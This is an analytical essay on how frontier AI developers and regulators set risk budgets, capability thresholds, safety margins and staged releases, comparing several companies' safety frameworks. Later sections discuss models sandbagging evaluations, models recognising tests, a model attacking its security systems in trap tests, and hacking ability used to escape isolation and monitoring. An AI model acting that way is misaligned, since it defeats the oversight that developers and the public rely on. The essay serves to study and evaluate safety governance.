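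A run of successes can justify a lower risk estimate for the next step, but it isn't a reason to restore the risk budget, because it doesn't undo the risk that people have already borne. If a developer starts a fresh 1 percent budget after every ten steps, the total risk reaches 9.6 percent after a hundred steps.

Developers can divide a risk budget among the components of an AI system as well as over time. *CENTRY* proposes setting a limit for each component and continually re-estimating the risks using the system's observed behaviour. Re-estimation is needed because a change in the data, computing power, model or conditions of use can alter the risk after the developer has approved the system.

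### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's cap is a budget of this kind. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the last and most demanding of four ways for the US government to slow AI development. The three simpler ones are a temporary halt to capability improvements, a requirement that companies reserve shares of their computing power for outside customers and published safety research, and a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, not derived from any calculation of how much risk people should accept.

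If each company stays exactly at the cap and the companies' risks are independent, the total chance of an existential catastrophe is:

| Period | One company | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 12 months | 11.4% | 30.4% | 45.3% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% | 59.5% |
| 36 months | 30.4% | 66.2% | 83.6% |

A limit of 1 percent a month for each of five companies permits about a 60 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months if the companies' risks are independent. Independence is close to the worst case. If the risks never overlapped, the combined risk would be 5 percent a month, or 60.3 percent over the period. If they overlapped completely, because a shared flaw would affect all five companies at once, the total would be 16.5 percent.

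Even for one company, 11.4 percent a year is more than a thousand times the level at which British regulators consider the risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable. To keep the whole industry's risk below 1 percent over 18 months, a regulator would have to hold each of five companies to about 0.011 percent a month, roughly a ninetieth of the cap. Whether developers could meet a limit that low and still keep to a deadline depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

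If the same limit applies to each company, two companies at the limit would have to halve their combined risk if they merged, and one company could double the risk it imposes by splitting in two. A regulator could avoid this by setting a limit for the whole industry and dividing it among companies, though it would then have to decide how much a newcomer gets.

Lifland and colleagues favour a risk cap in principle because it rewards whatever lowers risk. For example, companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if those were ten times less efficient, whereas a cap on computing power would give them no such reason. But they warn that risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse a risk cap more easily than a simpler rule.

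### Total risk and added risk

The cap limits the total risk a company creates. Many developers instead consider a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Tse and colleagues reason that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only does what cheap tools can already do. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those tools.

Whether a level of risk is tolerable depends on the baseline used for comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a standard fixed at one point in time from an assessment of the risk a model adds now.

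If each new model's risk is compared with that of existing models, total risk can keep growing without any developer breaking its rule. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 1 percent, and each new model is allowed to raise the current level by a tenth. If every model uses its full allowance, the chance reaches 2.6 percent after ten models and 10.8 percent after twenty-five. If the allowance were instead a tenth above the original 1 percent, the limit would stay at 1.1 percent, and the second model would exceed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth when assessors use existing models as the baseline, and calls it a slippery slope for open-weight releases in particular.

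Each company's model can add no risk beyond that of its competitors' models, even as the total risk rises. Suppose five companies each release a model that would give a terrorist all the help needed, and together the models raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 2 percent. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, although the five together have doubled the chance of an attack. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let the companies' standards weaken together.

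A limit on total risk has a different flaw, which is that it can block a model that would reduce the total. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the industry's total risk is already 3 percent. If a new model that helps defenders would lower the total to 2.9 percent, the total would still be over the limit, but blocking the model would leave everyone worse off. Other industries have rules for such cases. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones, and some risk standards allow a new danger if equal or greater risk reductions elsewhere offset it.

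A company deciding whether its own restraint would help has to consider how much risk its model would add, because withholding the model achieves little if people can download an equivalent. A regulator can restrain all the companies at once, so it has less excuse for ignoring the total risk. Anthropic has moved away from an absolute standard in its own policy, which makes it more important that someone else track the total risk.

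### Acceptance criteria in the European Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. For each risk, a provider has to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It can express these as ranges in percentages and euros, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

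The provider also sets measurable risk tiers in advance. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, though they may also use estimates of risk, and at least one must be above any the current model has reached. The provider must justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

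Acceptance criteria must include a safety margin for three kinds of error. The model may improve after its assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The Code gives no formula for this margin. Suppose a provider will accept a 1 percent yearly risk and thinks these errors could make the true risk 1.5, 2 and 2 times its estimate, respectively. Multiplied together, these factors could make the true risk six times the estimate, so the provider should proceed only if its estimate is below about 0.17 percent.

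If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the provider must reduce them before it proceeds, and restrict, withhold or withdraw the model where necessary. It must then reassess the risks. When it proceeds, it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees timing as the main constraint on that choice, since a company that has fixed its criteria beforehand cannot loosen them as a release decision approaches. That is a real constraint, although a company could still start with generous criteria. The chapter's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. If 15 providers each accepted an independent 1 percent yearly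 risk, the combined yearly risk would be about 14 percent, and the acceptance rules set no limit on it.

Adding up risks is hard even within one company. Four independent risks of 0.4 percent each would meet a limit of 0.5 percent per risk, but together they would come to 1.6 percent. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks usually assess risks one at a time, and that an overall assessment is either missing or only implicit. They also found that the frameworks often omit safety margins.

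### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody knows the numbers needed to apply them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with one in medicine. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly how much harm it does. With frontier AI, analysts can't even list the events to which they would assign probabilities. They also tend to infer future dangers from past ones, which leaves out dangers that have never occurred.

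The usual reply is that a release decision implies a probability whether or not the developer has written one down. If people could lose 1,000 and gain 5 from a new model, a developer that releases it for their benefit is acting as if the risk were below 0.5 percent. Stating the number lets other people challenge it. It can also expose inconsistency, for instance if a company's security spending makes sense only at a much higher risk than its release decisions imply.

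The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it yields only an upper limit that depends on what the developer believes, and a developer can believe its risk is low without evidence. To enforce a cap, an assessor has to distinguish a company whose risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a month from one whose risk is 2 percent. A clean record would take a long time to show the difference. Even if the risk were constant, one company would need 298 months, or almost 25 years, without a catastrophe to rule out a risk of 1 percent a month with 95 percent confidence.

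Lifland, who helped write the AI Futures Project's proposal, has since become more doubtful about relying on such assessments. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, and prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

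### Methods for producing estimates

The most developed methods break a disaster into steps that people know something about. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first use past incidents and historical frequencies to estimate each step for a world without language models. They then estimate how much a model would change each step. The added risk is the difference between the total risk with the model and the total without it.

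Ransomware criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. In an invented example, a hundred groups each attack 50 small firms a year, succeed 4 percent of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a yearly total of $40 million. If AI lets each group attack 75 firms and succeed 6 percent of the time, the total rises to $90 million, so AI adds $50 million. Someone who doubts the result can dispute the number of attacks or the success rate rather than the total.

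*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios ranging from phishing to ransomware. It connects the steps in a Bayesian network, where the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Ziosi and colleagues count nine such cybersecurity models. These improve on rating risk only as "high" or "low", but Ziosi and colleagues still consider risk modelling for frontier AI immature compared with other safety-critical fields.

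Experts review the estimates, and the methodology's developers tested whether they simply accept them. They asked one cybersecurity specialist to estimate twelve probabilities and sent along their own figures and reasons, having falsified three of them. This is a sensible check for deference, but spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value, and one reviewer is a very small sample.

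Errors also multiply across a long chain of estimates. If a scenario has five steps and each estimate could be off by a factor of two, a calculated risk of 0.1 percent could be anywhere from 0.003 to 3.2 percent. The errors will usually partly cancel, but a range that wide can't show whether a company is under a 1 percent cap. The risk of losing control over AI is even harder to estimate, because there are no past cases and no baseline without AI.

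Experiments can reduce uncertainty about individual steps. In a 2024 RAND study that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, researchers role-played planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference. That result applies to the models of the time, and it does not show whether the same teams would eventually have found a deadlier plan or another way to use the model to cause mass harm.

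Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters to estimate the risk of events without precedent. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government gives them a detailed account of an imaginary attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asks for their likely losses. For AI, one team would routinely write such scenarios, a separate team would estimate their probabilities and costs, and both would revise their work over repeated rounds.

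The underlying model treats losses as events that arrive at random, each with a random cost. Suppose recorded AI accidents cost $50 million a year, and underwriters judge that an imagined $100 billion disaster would happen once in 200 years. Including that disaster raises the expected annual loss from $50 million to $550 million. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers to be independent of the underwriters. They expect detailed scenarios to temper both exaggerated fears and complacency, because underwriters can check whether each link is plausible. They offer a mathematical argument for the process but don't estimate AI risk. The total still omits any disaster that the writers fail to imagine.

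## How capability thresholds stand in for risk

A developer may have no good estimate of the chance that somebody will use its model to start an epidemic, but it can test whether the model helps a novice through the laboratory steps where novices usually fail. Safety frameworks use capability thresholds mainly for this reason. The developer can run this test before release, and others can repeat it. A risk estimate also depends on attackers and public health agencies, which the developer doesn't control.

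OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if the capability behind it can be measured. The harm must also be plausible, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Replacing risk with capability loses some information. Suppose a model gives each attacker who uses it a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If ten attackers use it each year, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, and if a thousand do, it is one. A capability threshold treats both cases alike. It also doesn't change when laboratory equipment gets cheaper or criminals get better organised. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on tracking such outside changes, and ten received 10 percent or less.

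A framework connects a feared harm to a decision in six steps: a threat scenario, the capability that would enable it, a test for that capability, a result that triggers action, the safeguards required at that point, and the decision to proceed. A failure at any step can let a dangerous model through. If each step works 90 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones worked, all six work only about 53 percent of the time.

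### From a threat to a test

Meta's framework describes one of the more concrete scenarios, in which a model, without human help, breaks into a company network that follows best security practice, and does so quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. The capability that would enable this is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. xAI's framework divides the making of a biological weapon into five steps, and Stelling and colleagues call this the best published risk model in any of the twelve documents.

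A company can't set a threshold for a harm it hasn't thought of, and no company scored above 10 percent for looking for unknown kinds of danger. Companies also disagree about which known dangers need thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks because it did not meet the criteria, and now handles it through usage rules. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A very manipulative model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind without crossing any at OpenAI.

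Using a capability threshold to stand in for risk also requires a judgment about what currently stops attackers. For new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assumes that the main barrier is scarce expertise. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. If the main barrier is actually production, a model could cross this threshold without adding much danger. The opposite mistake is worse. A model with mediocre knowledge of biology but great skill at running laboratory equipment might add a lot of danger and stay below the threshold. OpenAI covers part of that gap with an alternative condition, which a model meets if it can use connected tools to complete the whole process of making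 a biological threat without human help.

Capabilities can also combine. OpenAI warns that a model able to both hack and work alone for long periods could get around its isolation and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other danger on the list.

OpenAI's test uses questions and tasks from five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the weapon's release. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), because a determined attacker might manage to do the same. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

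Developers can easily fall short of that standard. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that solves a task on 20 percent of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89 percent of the time, and the higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise a good answer.

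### From a result to a decision

A test score rarely triggers anything by itself. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the real threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study by human experts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that the framework contains no details of the tests, so outsiders have trouble checking this step. Anthropic has gone further and no longer commits to particular tests. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument about safety instead.

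A fixed test can become useless within months, and a company that has promised to rely on it would then have to follow a bad test or break its promise. Leaving the choice of test open avoids this problem, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure choose the evidence after seeing the results.

Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work and how well they must perform. Public documents usually omit the required level of performance. None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).

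The results that companies do publish need careful reading. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could make five independent attempts would have about a 36 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the classifiers and monitoring that back up the refusals.

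At most companies, the person who makes the final decision answers for revenue as well as safety. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or act without it, though a committee of the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

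### Five frameworks compared

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of threshold. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. The newer Tracked Capability Levels are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the new levels but describes the governance section as thin and the whole framework as dependent on internal judgment.

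OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025 and still applies, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. The rows for Meta and xAI describe the 2025 documents that Stelling and colleagues scored.

| Framework | What triggers action | What the company must then do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI that could sabotage high-stakes work, or automated research | Apply its planned protections. Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it alone | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
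| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High: secure the model and, for weapons and hacking, add safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, with board oversight |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | Review a safety case before launch, and before large internal use for advanced AI research capabilities | Internal governance bodies |
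| Meta, 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Stop development if protections fail | A leadership team |
| xAI, 2025 | Risk of over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse | Possibly shut the system down for a time | Unclear |

Meta's threshold covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a scenario, so if a competitor's model already enables it, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold, however dangerous it is. xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft, and its trigger is closer to a limit on harm than to a capability threshold.

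### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Automated research is Anthropic's most complicated threshold, though it has the company's shortest entry in the table. Anthropic worries that AI able to do the work of large, top-level research teams could speed up fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself so much that other countries and institutions could not adjust. For now, it tests models only on AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly lead to all the other dangers.

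A model can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is by making it possible to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers with its models at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean up to five times what the staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that did all their work would count at $5 billion a year but not at $6 billion. The limit is set above the cost of the staff, which makes sense because AI that is too expensive today may soon be cheap.

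This condition requires complete replacement, so a model that did 95 percent of the work would not meet it. But if that 95 percent took almost no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research could be up to 20 times faster. The second condition covers such cases because it applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

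"Twice as fast" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In an example from Anthropic, developers triple the computing power they use each year, and better algorithms triple what they get from each unit of it, for a 9-fold annual gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold gain, though twice the 9-fold gain, would be only about 1.3 times the old rate.

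Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough either. Suppose it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rose 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, while computing power still tripled. The total gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the old rate. To reach 81-fold, twice the old rate, without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their old pace.

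Anthropic compares the new rate of progress with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Progress must be twice as fast as both. It must also look likely to speed up further if the trend continues, and the speedup must not be mainly due to more staff or computing power.

In a July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI research tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason was that the slowdown and the help from AI might continue to cancel out. The decision fits the threshold's stated purpose of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic concedes has been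 hard to define. However, AI could be doing much of the research, with many chances to tamper with its successors, while the total rate of progress looked normal. Anthropic would have to catch that danger with its separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes work.

The second condition also takes time to observe. At the doubled rate, a company that waited six months to confirm the acceleration would make another 9-fold gain in that time. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which can shorten the delay if its forecasters are willing to predict a doubling early.

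Once a model crosses the threshold, the company should carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use other AI systems to search the logs for threats, and publish a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. Its internal testers should also become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

OpenAI's comparable thresholds are further apart. A model reaches its High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical level is to make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that for several months. If the 2024 rate was 9-fold a year, five times that pace would be a 59,000-fold gain in a year. A company could cross Anthropic's line by doubling its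 pace long before it met that condition. OpenAI's other route to Critical, a research agent better than any human scientist, might come sooner.

### Results near the line

A test is most useful when a model is clearly on one side of a threshold. Suppose models become dangerous at 60 points on some test, and random error moves scores by about 5 points (one standard deviation). A model whose true level is 62 will score below 60 about a third of the time. If the developer acts at 50 instead, it will miss that model less than 1 percent of the time, but a harmless model whose true level is 52 will lead the developer to act about two times in three.

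In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra's hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it treated that as reason enough to tighten controls. This rule is sensible near a threshold, and it builds in a safety margin that depends on the quality of the tests. A developer with poor tests will reach the point where it can't rule out danger much earlier than one with good tests. A company that wants to avoid unnecessary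 restrictions therefore has a reason to improve its tests.

The later evidence on Astra shows how a model can become too capable for a test to measure. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model is above a threshold, and it may not even show that the model is above it, since the training data could have included descriptions of the flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also watched it break out of a browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system. These results were much more convincing than the perfect score, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical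 level.

### Models that recognise tests

Averaging over many tests reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a model that deliberately does worse every time. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and proposes either testing in a way that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. For example, if a model scores 40 in ordinary testing and 70 after extra training to do its best on similar tasks, the developer should assume a score of at least 70. The extra training works only if the model can't also hold back during it.

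Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built traps from its hardest hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI regards this as evidence of better alignment, and it probably is some evidence, because Astra still solved some of the tasks honestly. But a model that recognised the traps would also have avoided attacking, so OpenAI would need to know whether Astra could distinguish them from real work.

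Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for misaligned systems but does not guarantee it, and warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. If a capable model can hide its capabilities, a low score becomes weaker evidence of low capability as true capability rises, which is when developers most need the score.

### How large should the margin be?

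A test result also goes out of date. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Over a gap of t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6):

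| Gap between tests | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

A developer that tests every six months could therefore find that its newest models handle tasks three times as long as its models could at the last test. Testing every model before release narrows the gap between measured and actual capability for public models, but models used internally can become more capable between tests. An old model can also improve when someone writes better scaffolding for it.

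The safety margin has to cover this growth, the time needed to build safeguards, and any capability that the tests missed. Suppose danger begins at a time horizon D. The developer tests every T months, needs L months to get safeguards ready, and works in a field where the horizon doubles every d months. Its tests understate the true horizon by a factor e. It should then act once the measured horizon reaches

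D / (e × 2^((T + L)/d))

Suppose danger begins with tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If a developer tests every six months, needs three months to prepare safeguards, and uses tests that understate the horizon by a factor of 1.5, the trigger should be about 19 hours. If the developer tested every month instead, the trigger could rise to 49 hours. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months and tests stayed six months apart, the trigger would drop to just over 3 hours.

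These numbers give only a rough sense of scale. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and nobody has a similar scale for help with biological weapons, where a model might be useless until it can explain one crucial step. A 50 percent success rate is also the wrong standard for some dangers. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only a 5 percent success rate, whereas an operation that a single mistake would expose may need 99 percent.

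Anthropic's first policy set an explicit margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and a dangerous capability. If scale grew 9-fold a year, the buffer would last almost ten months. At 81-fold a year, the rate that marks automated research, it would last less than five months, so a company testing every six months could use up the whole buffer between tests. Crossing the automated research threshold would therefore make the margins for every other danger too small.

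The buffer was hard to apply even at ordinary speed. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that no available technique could confidently predict how far away a threshold was. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates and lengthened the time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work. A careful test every six months may well be better than a rushed one every three. But at METR's current rate, the change raises the growth between tests from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold, which would require a wider buffer.

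Other companies have looser margins. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels provide an earlier warning, and OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. Neither company specifies how much earlier. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored don't commit to a regular testing schedule. Naver, a Korean internet company, is an exception and tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

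### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates corporate risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally important parts: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and others checked the scores for consistency.

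| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

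The lowest overall score was 8 percent, for Cohere, a Canadian developer. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third with 24 percent. The last row combines the best score any company earned on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would score three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from practices that one company has adopted and others have not. The lowest combined score is for analysing risks, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do that part well.

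The criteria include a clear policy to halt development if the required safeguards aren't ready. No company scored more than 50 percent on this criterion, and eight of the twelve scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level but did not mention withdrawing models already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which lets the company decide whether the risks meet that standard and whether to shut the system down. Anthropic was one of the four companies that scored 50 percent, but its score was for a version of its policy that included a pause commitment it has since dropped.

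Companies may do better or worse in practice than their written policies suggest. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document describing a model's tests and limits, despite having promised to share its test results. The scoring also rewards clear thresholds, even those set far too high. And the standard comes from industries that had decades to develop it, so a score of 34 percent does not mean that Anthropic manages a third of its risk. These caveats do less to weaken the finding about pauses. If-then commitments were originally meant to settle beforehand what a company would do, and a commitment that the company "may" stop leaves that decision mostly open.

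### The threshold as a guess about p

In the sequential gamble, a player should take the next step only if the chance of disaster, p, is below g/(V + g). A capability threshold replaces this calculation with a guess about the capability level at which p jumps. The developer assumes that p is low enough to ignore below that level, and too high above it unless safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level.

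With 1,000 at stake and 5 to gain, the limit on p is again about 0.5 percent. Suppose p is 0.01 percent for a model below the capability threshold, 2 percent for a model above it, and 0.1 percent for a model above it with safeguards. The framework then leads to the same decisions as the formula. The developer doesn't have to calculate p, as long as the threshold is in the right place and the safeguards work.

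The two rules lead to different decisions if p rises smoothly. Suppose p starts at 0.01 percent and doubles with each generation of models. The seventh generation then carries a risk of 0.64 percent, which is over the limit. If the developer has set its capability threshold at the ninth generation, it will release the seventh and eighth without the extra safeguards and without breaking its own rules. Small risks from models below the threshold also add up without triggering the safeguards.

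The threshold also leaves out the gain, g, and the stake, V. It is the same for a minor update as for a model that would cure cancer, and it doesn't change as people come to have more to lose. A developer that finds p has jumped at a different capability level can change the threshold for later models, but by then it has already taken the steps in between.

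## Release in stages and what each stage can show

A developer that can't tell whether a model is safe enough for everyone can release it to a few people first. Releasing in stages replaces one large risk with several smaller ones, and the developer can decide after each stage whether to continue.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm if everybody used it. Releasing it to everybody has an expected harm of 100 units. If the developer starts with 1 percent of users, a flawed model does only 10 units of harm at that stage. If the developer also has an 80 percent chance of noticing the flaw at that point and stopping, the expected harm falls to about 21 units.

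If the first stage can't reveal the flaw, staged release only delays the harm by a few months. If one person could do all 1,000 units of harm, for instance by starting an epidemic, a small first stage helps only when that person doesn't get access.

Developers usually release a model to staff first, then to outside testers, vetted organisations, the paying public and, for some models, anyone who downloads the weights. Staff see how the model handles long, real work. Outside testers attack safeguards they didn't build. Vetted organisations try the model on systems the developer has never seen. General release exposes the model to people with bad intentions, and open weights let people retrain it to remove its refusals.

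### The four sizes of GPT-2

An early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use it for propaganda and spam. It published the weights in four sizes, smallest first: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the largest one.

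Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. But the increase was small partly because of the model size OpenAI had chosen for the previous stage. If OpenAI had released more sizes in between, each increase would have looked harmless, but the total increase would have been the same.

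Other findings were less reassuring. A partner showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, although it had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9 percent. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

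Much of this evidence didn't depend on the public stages, since OpenAI's research partners were already studying the full model privately. Waiting also gained limited time, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models.

A leak can end the process even sooner. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

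### One model in two forms

GPT-2's stages differed in model size, whereas Anthropic now releases one model with two sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone, and its safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in their field.

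Anthropic widened access to these models over about nine months, with one reversal:

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff (Mythos Preview) |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations |
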